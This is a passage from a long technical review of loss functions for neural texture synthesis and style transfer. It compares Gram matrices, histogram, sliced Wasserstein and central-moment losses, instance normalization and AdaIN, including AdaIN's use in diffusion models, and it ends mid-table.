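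Later work makes the explanation less convincing. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* synthesised a texture for each of 5,640 photographs by matching Gram matrices of batch-normalisation outputs from the same kind of network. It describes the results as high quality and very similar to their sources. These outputs come before the rectifier, so their signs could flip. de Paolis and colleagues also used batch-normalisation outputs in most of the networks they compared. Both works concern texture synthesis, not style transfer, and weight the layers differently from the original method, so they don't directly contradict Huang and Gupta's observation. But they show that Gram matching can succeed on features taken before the rectifier.

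Another gap remains even for rectified features. Consider two images with three channels and four positions, with these feature vectors:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Second image | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In both images, each channel is active at two positions and each pair of channels is active together at one, so the Gram matrices, means and variances are identical. But only the second image has a position where all three channels are active. If the channels detected stripes, curves and the colour red, only the second image would contain a curved red stripe. A Gram matrix misses such combinations, however many channels it covers, because each entry describes at most two channels.

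### Matching the histogram of each channel

If the loss also compared the channel means, the Gram matrix would determine the covariances, and a change in mean could no longer offset a change in variance. A loss based on the kernel (1 + x · y)² compares both the means and the Gram matrix. Risser and colleagues went further and matched the histogram of each channel, the full set of values it takes regardless of position.

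A loss that compares two histograms bin by bin has zero gradient nearly everywhere, because a tiny change in a response almost never moves it into another bin. Risser and colleagues instead remap the responses of each channel so that their histogram matches the example's. They treat the remapped values as fixed targets, and the loss is the squared distance between the current responses and these targets. For the black-and-white map above, with four positions and the grey map as the example, every target is 0.71 and the loss is about 1.17. Minimising this loss raises the zeros and lowers the ones, whereas the Gram loss is already zero.

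They added this term to the Gram loss, along with a small smoothing term. In their comparison, Gram matrices gave better textures than channel means alone. Histograms alone kept the image intensity steadier but sometimes broke up small structures, as one would expect, since a histogram loss ignores which channels respond together. Combining Gram matrices and histograms worked best. They computed the Gram loss at the first layer of each of the first four blocks, but the histogram loss only at conv4_1 and conv1_1. The histogram loss at conv4_1 removed the drift but tended to blend features and create colour gradients absent from the example, because that layer's large receptive fields overlap. Adding the histogram loss at conv1_1 reduced these artefacts.

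The improvement supports the explanation of the drift, but it doesn't show that full histograms are necessary. Risser and colleagues mention matching further moments as an alternative but go straight to histograms, so matching the means alongside the Gram matrices might have been enough. For finished images, they report good results after 700 iterations on average, while Gram-based synthesis was sometimes still unstable after 1,000. These comparisons are harder to interpret because their full method also builds the image from coarse to fine and sets the loss weights automatically, and both could improve the result without any histogram loss.

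In the three-channel example, each channel has the same histogram in both images, so the loss is still zero with the histogram term included.

### Projecting, sorting and comparing

A loss that compares the whole feature distribution would detect all of these missed differences. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to move one set of points onto another, where the work grows with the distance each point moves. It is zero only if the two sets coincide. But computing it requires finding the best way to pair up thousands of feature vectors. Kalischek and colleagues put this computation at the order of n³ log n for n positions, which is too slow for a loss that the optimiser evaluates at every step.

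On a line, the optimal pairing matches the values of the two sets in order from smallest to largest, so finding it only requires sorting. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a family of methods that use this fact, starting with work in computer graphics from 2011. The sliced Wasserstein distance is computed by projecting all vectors onto a random direction, solving the one-dimensional problem there, and averaging the result over many directions.

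Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, use this distance in place of the Gram loss. For one layer, their loss is

average over directions v of (1/M) ‖ sort(v · f_k) − sort(v · f̂_k) ‖²

where v has length one, and sort(v · f_k) is the sorted list of the example's M projected feature vectors. A single direction can hide a difference, but the projections in all directions together determine a distribution completely, much as X-ray measurements from all angles determine a cross-section of the body in a CT scan. In the three-channel example, the projections onto any single channel agree. Along the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3, they are 0, 2, 2, 2 for the first image and 1, 1, 1, 3 for the second, each divided by √3, and this direction contributes a loss of 1/3.

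Heitz and colleagues apply the loss to the first 12 convolutional layers of VGG-19 (its first four blocks). In each layer, they use as many random directions as there are channels. Using fewer directions reduces the computation per step but makes the gradient noisier, so the optimiser needs more steps. They redraw the directions regularly because a fixed finite set could permanently miss a difference. With these settings, the loss takes 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation as the Gram loss. To synthesise an image several times larger than the example, they repeat each entry in the example's sorted lists.

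If the sliced Wasserstein loss is exactly zero, the Gram loss must be zero too, because equal distributions have equal second moments. Optimisers never reach exactly zero, so Heitz and colleagues tracked both losses during synthesis. Minimising the sliced Wasserstein loss also lowered the Gram loss, but minimising the Gram loss didn't lower the sliced Wasserstein loss in the same way. Gram matching therefore leaves differences between the feature distributions in practice, as the algebra allows, even though the features must all come from one image.

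The images show the same difference. Gram matching gave textures with oscillating contrast, as Risser and colleagues had found, and two crops of different sizes from one texture gave inconsistent results. Sliced Wasserstein matching gave evenly sharp textures that were consistent between the crops. Heitz and colleagues also used this loss to train networks that generate textures directly, including one that covers 32 textures. They judged all these results by eye, without an observer study, but their main comparison is cleaner than Risser and colleagues' because it used both losses in the same kind of optimisation from white noise, without additional terms.

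Trying to compare more of the distribution does not guarantee a better texture. Heitz and colleagues also tested two losses that others had designed to compare whole distributions in style transfer, the contextual loss and a relaxed version of the Wasserstein distance. With the content loss switched off, both gave worse textures than the Gram loss. The contextual loss compares all pairs of positions, and its memory use limited it to images of about 100 × 100 pixels. Neither loss is complete in the mathematical sense, so these results are not evidence against complete losses. They show that a loss's success in style transfer is weak evidence that it will produce good textures, because in style transfer the content image supplies much of the structure.

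Like sliced Wasserstein matching, Li and colleagues' Gaussian kernel can in theory detect any difference between two feature distributions, but they reported no advantage for it. Sliced Wasserstein matching produced a visible gain, perhaps because it sorts and compares every projected value and has no kernel width to choose, while their kernel estimate used only a sample of the features.

### Adding higher moments

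Kalischek and colleagues extend the comparison through moments. Their loss, the central moment discrepancy, comes from domain adaptation:

Σ_i a_i ‖ c_i(P) − c_i(Q) ‖, for i from 1 to K

Here c_1 is the mean, and for higher i, c_i is the average of the i-th powers of deviations from the mean. The second central moment is the variance, the third reflects asymmetry, and the fourth depends strongly on how heavy the tails are. The weights a_i set the importance of each order. Because the mean is subtracted first, a change in the mean can no longer cancel a change in the variance. Kalischek and colleagues note that losses based on raw moments penalise small shifts of the mean too heavily, and subtracting the mean avoids this too. In the channel with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, raising the mean by one percent changes the raw second moment by about 2, while doubling the variance changes it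 by 1.

If values lie in a bounded range, the infinite list of their moments completely determines their distribution. Kalischek and colleagues therefore use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to squeeze the pre-rectifier convolution outputs between 0 and 1. They use only moments up to order K = 5, because the largest possible contribution shrinks as the order rises and higher orders had little influence in their experiments.

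They first tried the loss on a single-channel problem. The starting distribution was Beta(2, 3), which has one hump, and the target was Beta(0.5, 0.45), whose values pile up near 0 and 1. With 10,000 samples from each, gradient descent on losses limited to first and second moments failed to align the two, and so did a method based on transport between normal distributions. Matching five central moments aligned them well, and matching further moments reduced the remaining error. This confirms the mathematical prediction for distributions that differ in shape, but does not show how much such differences affect stylised images.

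Kalischek and colleagues switched individual moments on and off in style transfer. The fifth moment still added visible elements of the style, for example on the chin and cap of one portrait. Odd moments mostly changed overall brightness and contrast, and even moments mostly changed colours and fine texture, though no moment corresponded neatly to a single visual property. In comparisons with other methods, the red of a photographed parrot carried over into the results of several, including the Gram-based one, but not into theirs. They take this as a sign that higher moments carry some information about local colour. An optimiser can also respond to additional loss terms in ways unrelated to style, so the ablation is stronger evidence that higher moments affect the image than that they make the style more faithful.

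Kalischek and colleagues leave most moments out of the loss they compute, because a complete set of third moments for 512 channels would contain about 22.5 million numbers per layer. They use only powers of single channels, which gives five numbers per channel and 7,360 over the five style layers. This omits all products of different channels, which make up nearly all of a Gram matrix. They acknowledge that matching these moments could match the full distributions only if the channels were independent. They have no evidence that the channels are independent, and see no simple way to measure how much information the simplification loses.

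The central moment loss is thus not a fuller version of the Gram loss. It compares more about each channel and nothing about how channels combine. The table shows whether each loss is zero or positive for examples of five kinds of difference:

| The two images differ in | Gram | Gram and histograms | Central moments, per channel | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean traded for variance | zero | positive | positive | positive |
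| Sign of all responses, (1, …, 1) against (−1, …, −1) | zero | positive | positive | positive |
| How often two channels respond together | positive | positive | zero | positive |
| Whether three channels ever respond together, with equal pairs | zero | zero | zero | positive |
| Arrangement of the same feature vectors | zero | zero | zero | zero |

### Complete for single positions only

The last row of the table applies to any loss that compares feature distributions. Heitz and colleagues demonstrate this with features arranged in a checkerboard. Their loss cannot reproduce the pattern, because any arrangement of the same features has the same distribution. They restore the pattern by attaching a position label to each feature vector.

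A stationary statistic can involve several positions at once, as Julesz's second-order statistics and Portilla and Simoncelli's correlations between neighbouring filter outputs do. For example, a checkerboard and a random arrangement of the same squares differ in how often neighbours match, which is a stationary property. Heitz and colleagues' description of their sliced Wasserstein loss as the upper bound of what a stationary statistic can extract from a network's layers is therefore too strong. The loss fully captures the distribution of single feature vectors, but it depends on relations between positions only as far as one receptive field covers them. *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss* (Yin, 2022) adds statistics at several scales to capture longer-range structure without labels.

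### When the match is too close

Huang and Gupta approximate the full Wasserstein distance differently, using small networks called critics. They attach a critic with three hidden layers of 256 units to each of five layers, and train it to estimate the distance between the painting's features and the new image's features. They then change the new image to reduce these estimates. The method resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to detect flaws in another's output, but it adjusts the pixels of a single image instead of training a second network to generate images.

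Without a content image, the critics reproduced large-scale textures better than Gram matrices or channel means and standard deviations. From the third layer on, the output contained recognisable brushstrokes and swirls, and even stars and dark spires from the painting. At the fifth layer, it nearly recreated the painting's overall structure. This became a problem in style transfer because objects from the painting began to appear in the photograph, and Huang and Gupta had to limit some transfers to the first three or four layers.

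Such leakage is predictable when deep layers are matched more closely. In a 256 × 256 image, conv5_1 has only 256 positions, and each receptive field is 156 pixels across. Reproducing all 256 feature vectors means reproducing large, overlapping pieces of the painting, with little freedom in how they fit together. Style transfer therefore benefits from leaving out some of the information that the Gram matrix misses. Huang and Gupta's own results show that beyond some point a closer match no longer gives a better transfer, which suggests that style is not simply the feature distribution at these layers.

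### Do people prefer the results?

Two studies asked people to choose among stylised images. Kalischek and colleagues combined each of 31 photographs with each of 20 artworks using six methods, which produced 620 images per method. They showed the six results for a pair side by side in random order, and 56 participants cast 2,704 votes for the image that best transferred the style. An equal split would give each method 16.7 percent of the votes.

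| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central moments | 587 | 21.7% |
| Gram matrices | 533 | 19.7% |
| Best transport method | 523 | 19.3% |

Central moments got the most votes, but only 54 more than Gram matrices. Even if all votes were independent, two equally popular methods would differ by at least this much about one time in ten by chance. The votes were not independent, because each person cast 48 on average, so the evidence is weaker still. The study does show that a loss without products of channels can compete with the Gram loss. Matching central moments took only about 10 percent longer, 33.6 seconds compared with 30.5 for 500 iterations on a 512 × 512 image.

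Huang and Gupta surveyed 47 people and received 160 responses about five pairs of images. Their Wasserstein method received 59 votes, a faster network-based method 48, and the Gram method 31. The gap between the Wasserstein and Gram methods is substantial for such a small survey, but the top two methods are too close to separate. Five pairs are very few, and for two of them Huang and Gupta had limited their own method to the first three or four layers to prevent leakage.

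Neither survey isolates the effect of the loss, because the competing methods also differed in their networks or stopping rules. Kalischek and colleagues also note that a single method can give very different images depending on how it weights style against content. The best evidence that a fuller comparison helps texture synthesis is still Heitz and colleagues' controlled experiment, which did not include a survey. The case for fuller comparisons in style transfer is weaker.

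### Which losses researchers use now

Recent work has mostly adopted these losses without testing them against each other on network features. *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) trains grids of simple interacting cells to grow textures. It uses the sliced Wasserstein loss with 32 random directions and cites Heitz and colleagues for the claim that this loss is superior. *Improved 3D Scene Stylization via Text-Guided Generative Image Editing with Region-Based Control* (2025) uses the same loss to apply a style to three-dimensional scenes. *Differentiable Expectation-Maximisation and Applications to Gaussian Mixture Model Optimal Transport* (2025) summarises the features of each of three VGG-19 layers as a mixture of three normal distributions, which captures more than a single mean and covariance but less than the full distribution. Once the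 mixtures are fitted, the method no longer needs the style painting.

The Gram matrix is also still in use. *GramStatTexNet* (2026) computes it from a multi-scale bank of pyramid filters like Portilla and Simoncelli's. It then trains a single layer to compress the entries into fewer statistics, so that crops of the same texture have similar values.

*MotifFlow* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison to score style transfer. It measures colour by the sliced Wasserstein distance between the pixel colours of the output and the style image, over 64 fixed directions. It measures texture by the distance between the Gram matrices of their greyscale versions. The Gram distance misses the same differences when used as a score as when used as a loss, so an image whose contrast drifts could still receive a good texture score. A fuller distance would detect that drift, but it might not agree better with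 human judgement. De Paolis and colleagues tested how well Gram matrices sort textures into the categories people use, but left the same test of more elaborate statistics to future work.

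## Why do channel means and variances alone transfer so much of a style?

Histogram and sliced Wasserstein losses compare more of a feature distribution than Gram-matrix matching does, but some of the most widely used style transfer methods compare only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. For conv4_1, that is 1,024 numbers, while the Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. These methods came from attempts to speed up style transfer, and their developers were surprised that so few statistics were enough.

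### Instance normalization

Gatys and colleagues' method optimises every image from scratch. In 2016, two groups instead trained feed-forward convolutional networks to produce the stylised image in a single pass. They trained each network on many photographs to minimise the content and Gram losses, and each network could apply only one style. The first versions were faster than optimisation but produced worse images.

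Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, report that a network trained on 16 photographs gave better images than one trained on thousands, and that the worst artefacts appeared along the borders. They suspected that contrast made the training task too hard for the layers available. The Gram loss pushes the output towards the contrast of the painting, so a dull and a vivid version of the same photograph should give nearly the same result. The network therefore has to discard the photograph's contrast by dividing by a quantity measured over the whole image, an operation that is hard to build from convolutions and rectifiers.

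The networks already contained batch normalization, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. But it computes both over a batch of several images, so a dull photograph among vivid ones stays dull. Instance normalization computes them for each image separately:

y_ik = (x_ik − μ_i) / √(σ_i² + ε)

Here x_ik is the response of channel i at position k, μ_i and σ_i are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the positions of that one image, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel with responses 1, 3, 5, 7 and one with responses 10, 30, 50, 70 give almost the same output.

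Ulyanov and colleagues replaced every batch normalization layer with instance normalization in two network designs, and both produced much better images. *Improved Texture Networks* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) adds that the training loss fell much faster. The researchers also used the networks' outputs as starting images for Gatys and colleagues' optimization. The optimization changed the instance-normalized network's output only slightly, so that output was already close to a minimum of the loss. The two kinds of normalization worked equally well for texture synthesis, which involves no photograph. This fits the idea that instance normalization helps by removing something from the photograph.

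Instance normalization may remove more than contrast. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, trained single-style networks with batch or instance normalization on three versions of the same photographs. On the originals, the style loss fell faster with instance normalization. They then equalized the brightness histograms of all the photographs, which should have removed the advantage if contrast were the whole explanation, but the advantage remained. Finally, they used an existing style transfer network to repaint all the photographs in one style, different from the target style. The advantage was then much smaller, and the batch-normalized network learned as fast as the instance-normalized one had on the originals.

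Huang and Belongie conclude that instance normalization removes the photograph's style. Their experiment is good evidence against the simple contrast explanation, but their conclusion is partly circular. Training with a Gram loss had taught the repainting network to give all photographs similar channel statistics, and instance normalization removes differences in those statistics. The experiment shows that these differences between photographs slow training, but calling them differences in style already assumes that feature statistics carry style.

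### One network for many paintings

After normalising a channel, an instance normalization layer multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, found that these two numbers per channel are all that has to change from one painting to another. Their layer computes

z = γ_s (x − μ) / σ + β_s

where s is the painting. All the paintings share the convolution weights. Of the network's roughly 1.6 million parameters, only about 3,000, or 0.2 percent, belong to any one painting. A single network learned 32 very different works this way, including van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, a Lichtenstein print and Bruegel's *The Tower of Babel*.

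Sharing the weights made the results only slightly worse. For ten Monet paintings, Dumoulin and colleagues compared one shared network with ten separate ones. The shared network's content loss was about 9 percent higher, and its style loss did not differ significantly. To add another Monet to the network of 32 styles, they froze the convolution weights and trained only new scales and shifts. After 5,000 steps, the results were comparable to those of a separate network trained for 40,000. Averaging the scales and shifts of two paintings gave a plausible blend of their styles.

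The network was still trained on the Gram loss, so about 3,000 scales and shifts were enough to steer it towards images with a given painting's Gram matrices. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the shared convolutions encode "elements of style", which each painting's scales and shifts strengthen or suppress. They didn't test this. Another possibility they mention is that the network doesn't use its full capacity, since smaller versions gave similar results.

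The scales and shifts also act on the channels of the painting network, not those of VGG-19. Training could arrange these channels in whatever way made scaling and shifting effective. The result therefore shows that scales and shifts are enough to control a network trained to respond to them, but not that the means and variances of VGG-19's features define a style.

### Taking the statistics from any image

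Conditional instance normalization, as Dumoulin and colleagues call their layer, still needs some training for each new painting. Huang and Belongie dropped this requirement by computing the scale and shift directly from the style image. For a channel with responses x in the photograph and y in the painting, adaptive instance normalization is

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

AdaIN has no parameters to learn. Suppose one channel's responses to the photograph at four positions are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have mean 4 and standard deviation √5, or about 2.24. Suppose its responses to the painting have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting 4 from the photograph's responses and dividing by √5 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying by 1 and adding 10 gives 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34. The channel now has the painting's mean and standard deviation, but its strongest response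 is still at the fourth position and its weakest at the first. The photograph's layout survives because AdaIN applies the same scaling and shift at every position.

AdaIN also brings the Gram matrix closer to the painting's. The channel's second moment rises from 21 to 101, which is the painting's diagonal Gram entry divided by M. Every other diagonal entry matches exactly too. For two different channels i and j, scaling and shifting don't change the correlation coefficient ρ_ij, so it keeps the photograph's value. After AdaIN, the entry divided by M is

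μ_i μ_j + σ_i σ_j ρ_ij

with the painting's means and standard deviations and the photograph's correlation. It differs from the painting's own entry only by σ_i σ_j times the difference between the two correlations. If the means are large compared with the standard deviations, most of the entry is already right. The remaining error matters more for sparse channels. A rectified channel that is active at fewer than half of the positions always has a standard deviation larger than its mean.

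The algebra is only part of the explanation, because the same formula has much less effect on simpler channels. Applying it to the red, green and blue values of a photograph changes only the colours. In conv4_1, each response depends on a region 68 pixels across and can register a complex pattern. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in this channel, and AdaIN gives the photograph's features the same high average. A single mean can summarise many relations between neighbouring pixels because the network has already combined those pixels into one response.

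### The full AdaIN network

AdaIN produces altered features, and a second network has to turn them back into an image. Huang and Belongie's system works in three steps:

1. An encoder, consisting of VGG-19 up to relu4_1 (the output of conv4_1 after its rectifier), computes the features of the photograph and the painting.
2. AdaIN gives each of the photograph's 512 channels the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the painting. Call the result t.
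3. A decoder, built roughly as a mirror image of the encoder, converts t into the stylised image.

Huang and Belongie kept the encoder fixed and trained only the decoder, using about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, in random pairs cropped to 256 × 256 pixels. The content loss is the distance between t and the features that VGG-19 computes from the decoder's output. The style loss compares the channel means and standard deviations of the output with the painting's at relu1_1, relu2_1, relu3_1 and relu4_1, as one of Li and colleagues' losses does. The two losses are compatible at relu4_1 because t already has the painting's statistics. To match the statistics at the three shallower layers, the decoder has to generate suitable fine detail from the deeper features alone.

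Huang and Belongie tested AdaIN by replacing it with concatenation, so the decoder received the feature maps of both images and had to learn to combine them. It reached a low style loss, but the content loss did not fall, and contours of objects in the style image appeared in the output. AdaIN prevents this because the style image contributes only 1,024 numbers, none of which encodes position. Normalization layers inside the decoder also worsened the results, especially instance normalization, which tends to pull every output towards the same style.

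They also compared a single pass through the network with Gatys and colleagues' optimisation method, whose objective they changed to use means and standard deviations, like the network's. Averaged over 10 styles and 50 photographs, the network's style loss was about as low as the optimisation's after 50 to 100 iterations. The optimisation normally ran for 500 iterations and reached lower values, so the network only approximates its final result.

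Processing time fell from 14.17 seconds to 0.018 for a 256 × 256 image and from 46.75 seconds to 0.065 for a 512 × 512 image, not counting the time to encode the painting. Networks limited to one style or to 32 styles were faster, at 0.011 and 0.038 seconds for the two sizes. Huang and Belongie attribute their slower speed to their larger, VGG-based network.

### How much of the work does the decoder do?

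Many different textures share the same 1,024 channel statistics, but the decoder produces only one of them. It learned which details usually go with which statistics by training on tens of thousands of paintings. Part of the style in the output may therefore come from what the decoder learned about paintings in general.

*Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) provides indirect evidence that a network that transfers style through channel scales and shifts works on new paintings partly because it has learned from similar ones. Ghiasi and colleagues extended Dumoulin and colleagues' design with a second network that predicts the scales and shifts from the painting, and trained both networks together. The style loss on unseen paintings kept improving until the training set reached about 16,000 paintings. The loss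 on an unseen painting also correlated closely with the distance from its Gram matrix to the nearest one in the training set (r² = 0.9). Huang and Belongie did not vary the number of training paintings, but their decoder probably depends on its training in the same way.

The training images do not have to be paintings, however. When Ghiasi and colleagues trained on 5,640 photographs of textures instead, the style loss on unseen paintings rose from about 19,500 to 26,700, but the stylisations looked similar. Li and colleagues also transferred style with a loss on the same statistics and no trained decoder. The statistics themselves must therefore carry much of the style.

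Ghiasi and colleagues also compared their method with AdaIN and with direct optimisation:

| Method | Style loss | Content loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 11,200 | 90,900 |
| Learned scales and shifts | 19,500 | 89,400 |
| AdaIN | 25,600 | 123,000 |

They conclude that a learned mapping from painting to scales and shifts is better than AdaIN's fixed rule. But the measure favours their method, because they trained on this Gram loss and this content loss. Huang and Belongie trained on means and standard deviations, and compared the output with t instead of the photograph's own features. Some of the gap may reflect the different objectives.

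Huang and Belongie remark, without giving figures, that a Gram loss produced similar results in their system, and that they chose means and standard deviations because this was conceptually cleaner. Their system cannot properly test whether the products of different channels matter, because whichever loss trains the decoder, the only information it receives about the painting is the means and standard deviations at relu4_1. A decoder trained with a Gram loss can learn which correlations are typical for such statistics, but it cannot determine which correlations a new painting has.

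*Style Transfer* (2025), a survey of the field's first decade, recommends replacing Gram matrices with means and standard deviations because the computation then grows with the number of channels C rather than with C². It calls the replacement "perceptually faithful". Huang and Belongie were more cautious about their network, conceding that for some images its quality was slightly behind that of both Gatys and colleagues' method and a network trained for a single style. They suggest that transferring correlations or whole histograms might improve it.

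A later user study found a larger gap. *Harnessing the Latent Diffusion Model for Training-Free Image Style Transfer* (Masui, Otani and colleagues, 2024) reports 5,280 ratings of seven methods on a five-point scale. The AdaIN network scored 2.29 for overall quality and 2.66 for texture transfer, while Gatys and colleagues' method scored 2.89 and 3.65. In a separate measurement, the AdaIN network's Gram loss was only about a third higher. The study compares whole systems, so the AdaIN network's lower ratings could come from its single pass through a decoder as much as from the missing correlations.

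### AdaIN in diffusion models

Recent style transfer mostly uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and then decode the result into pixels. In the version that Masui and colleagues used, the latent has four channels of 64 × 64 positions. To restyle a photograph, a method typically turns it into a noisy latent, then removes the noise guided by a style image. Many of these methods still use AdaIN but apply it in different places.

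Masui and colleagues applied AdaIN at several places in the same model, without training anything. Applying it to the latent transferred only the overall colour, and applying it to the model's noise prediction did almost nothing. Applying it to the feature maps of every convolutional layer in the denoising network transferred texture while mostly keeping the photograph's colours. A transform that also matches covariances failed at the same layers, which they attribute to extreme feature values.

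They attribute the weak effect on the latent to its small number of channels. Its four channels have only eight means and standard deviations, compared with 1,024 at relu4_1. The experiment supports the earlier point about colour channels, that how much AdaIN transfers depends on what the channels represent. It also shows that AdaIN can transfer texture without a decoder trained for style transfer. But Stable Diffusion's training images presumably included a lot of art, so the model is no more neutral about style than Huang and Belongie's decoder.

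Later methods that apply AdaIN to latents use it mainly for colour. *SPG* (2025) reports that without AdaIN, images completely miss the colour distribution of the style reference. *CoCoDiff* (2026) compares results with and without AdaIN and credits AdaIN with harmonising colour and tone.

Several methods have had to weaken AdaIN or supplement it to preserve the photograph's content. *Domain Generalizable Portrait Style Transfer* (2025) applies AdaIN to the starting latents, then combines coarse components from the reference with fine components from the photograph. *HAM* (2026) finds that mixing the starting noise with AdaIN alone clearly degrades the content's identity, so it adds back some of the photograph's own noise. In these models, the starting noise also determines much of the image's structure, so changing its statistics affects structure as well as style.

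*AttenST* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted average of the two images' means and standard deviations, 60 percent from the style image and 40 percent from the photograph. It transfers style mainly through self-attention, a type of layer in which every position computes a query, a key and a value. Each position compares its query with all the keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. *AttenST* keeps the photograph's queries but replaces its keys and values with those of the style image, so every position in the photograph takes its appearance from similar positions in the style image.

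Huang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time and measured the effect on 800 stylised images. FID measures the distance from the style images, and LPIPS measures the perceptual difference from the photograph. ArtFID combines the two as (1 + LPIPS)(1 + FID), and lower is better for all three.

| Version of *AttenST* | ArtFID | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.693 | 18.559 | 0.467 |
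| Ordinary AdaIN instead of the weighted form | 31.093 | 19.772 | 0.497 |
| Without style attention | 40.133 | 25.839 | 0.495 |

Removing the style attention worsens the results far more than changing the form of AdaIN. The comparison includes no version without AdaIN, so it doesn't measure what AdaIN contributes. The benefit of the weighted form is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that giving the photograph's statistics more weight worsens FID, which implies that ordinary AdaIN, where this weight is zero, should have the best FID, but in the table its FID is worse than the weighted form's.

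*Scheduled Style Injection* (Kulkarni, 2026) studies StyleID, a 2024 method that divides the task in a similar way. StyleID applies AdaIN to the starting latent and replaces keys and values in the attention layers. Kulkarni tested more than 35 configurations, varying how strongly attention preserves the photograph at each layer and step, but left AdaIN unchanged in all of them. AdaIN's separate contribution is therefore unknown here too.

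AdaIN can also be applied inside attention layers. *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention* (Hertz, Voynov and colleagues, 2023) generates sets of images with different subjects in one style. Each new image attends to its own positions and to those of a reference image. AdaIN gives the new image's queries and keys the same channel means and standard deviations as the reference's queries and keys. Without this step, the images in a set were much less consistent in style, and Hertz and colleagues suspected that this was because too little attention reached the reference.

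Here AdaIN helps transfer the style, but much of the style comes from the reference's values. *Only-Style* (2025) gives the same explanation, that AdaIN raises the similarity scores between the new image and the reference, so more information flows between them. *AlignedGen* (2025) uses the same operation in transformer-based diffusion models. *ConsiStyle* (2025) finds colour shifts when AdaIN is removed from its method. These results are evidence that matching channel statistics is useful, but not that the statistics contain the whole style.

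The original AdaIN network still does well on automatic scores. In *AttenST*'s comparison, its ArtFID of 32.5 is better than that of five of the six earlier diffusion-based methods. In Kulkarni's table, it almost equals StyleID in style, with an FID of 18.24 against 18.13, but it preserves the photograph less well, with an LPIPS of 0.608 against 0.505. However, FID compares the means and covariances of deep network features, so it may favour methods that match feature statistics. People in Masui and colleagues' study preferred the diffusion-based method DiffuseIT to the AdaIN network, by 2.59 to 2.29, although AdaIN's ArtFID is much better, at 32.5 against 42.0.

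## What do correlations add beyond means and variances?

AdaIN transfers much of a style using only the mean and variance of each channel. In conv4_1, 130,816 of the Gram matrix's 131,328 distinct entries are correlations between different channels. These correlations contain information that means and variances lack, but it is less clear how much they improve the images.

### Neither set of statistics contains the other

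The two-channel layer with A = (1, 0, 1, 0) and B = (1, 0, 0, 1) has the same channel means and variances as a layer in which B′ = (0, 1, 0, 1) replaces B. B and B′ both have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so a loss on means and standard deviations is zero. The Gram matrices differ, because A and B are both active at one position, so G_AB = 1, while A and B′ are never active together, so the same entry is 0. If the first channel detected red and the second detected stripes, the first image would contain a red stripe, and the second would contain unstriped red patches and stripes of other colours.

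Conversely, equal Gram matrices allow different means, because a change in variance can compensate. The means and the full covariance matrix together determine both sets of statistics. The cleanest way to measure what correlations add is therefore to compare matching means and variances with matching means and full covariances. Matching the Gram matrix instead would add information about correlations but also stop fixing the means and variances separately.

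### Why averages in deep layers record combinations

The mean of a unit in the next layer can depend on whether two channels are active at the same positions. Suppose the unit computes max(0, A + B − 1), a weighted sum followed by a rectifier, as in any layer of VGG-19. With B, its outputs at the four positions are 1, 0, 0, 0, so its mean is 1/4. With B′, its outputs are all 0. When A and B are always 0 or 1, the unit computes their product, so its mean is G_AB divided by the number of positions. For intermediate responses, its output can differ from the product. For example, if A and B are both 1/2 everywhere, their product averages 1/4, but the unit outputs 0.

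The means of deeper units can also depend on patterns that the shallower layer's Gram matrix misses. In the earlier three-channel example, the two images have the same Gram matrix, but only one has positions where all three channels are active together. A unit computing max(0, A + B + C − 2) averages 1/4 in that image and 0 in the other. Because VGG-19's filters cover 3 × 3 positions, a unit can also add A's response at one position to B's response at the next. Its mean then depends on how often the two features occur side by side, whereas a Gram entry only combines responses at the same position.

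However, a layer has far fewer channels than the layer below it has pairs of channels. The 64 channels of conv1_1 form 2,016 pairs, but conv1_2 has only 64 channels. The channel means of deeper layers can therefore capture only some of the coincidences, or mixtures of several, and which ones they capture depends on what helped the network recognise objects.

Scattering networks provide more formal support. These are convolutional networks with fixed wavelet filters, which take the magnitude of each filter's output before filtering it again. *Classification with Scattering Operators* (2010) calls the averages from the second layer onwards co-occurrence coefficients. It filters one texture to match the power spectrum of another. The first-layer averages of the two then agree up to estimation error, but the deeper ones still differ. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) explains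 that first-layer averages depend mostly on second-order moments of the pixels, while second-layer averages depend on moments up to order four. For two textures with the same spectrum, a normalised distance between the averages was 1 in the first layer, too small to separate the textures, and 5 in the second. VGG-19 has learned filters instead of fixed wavelets, but it also alternates filtering with a nonlinear step.

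### How few statistics are enough?

Gatys and colleagues found their texture model "heavily overparameterised" and tried three ways of shrinking it:

| Statistics matched | Number | Result, in Gatys and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices of all layers up to pool4 | 852,000 | Almost indistinguishable from the original |
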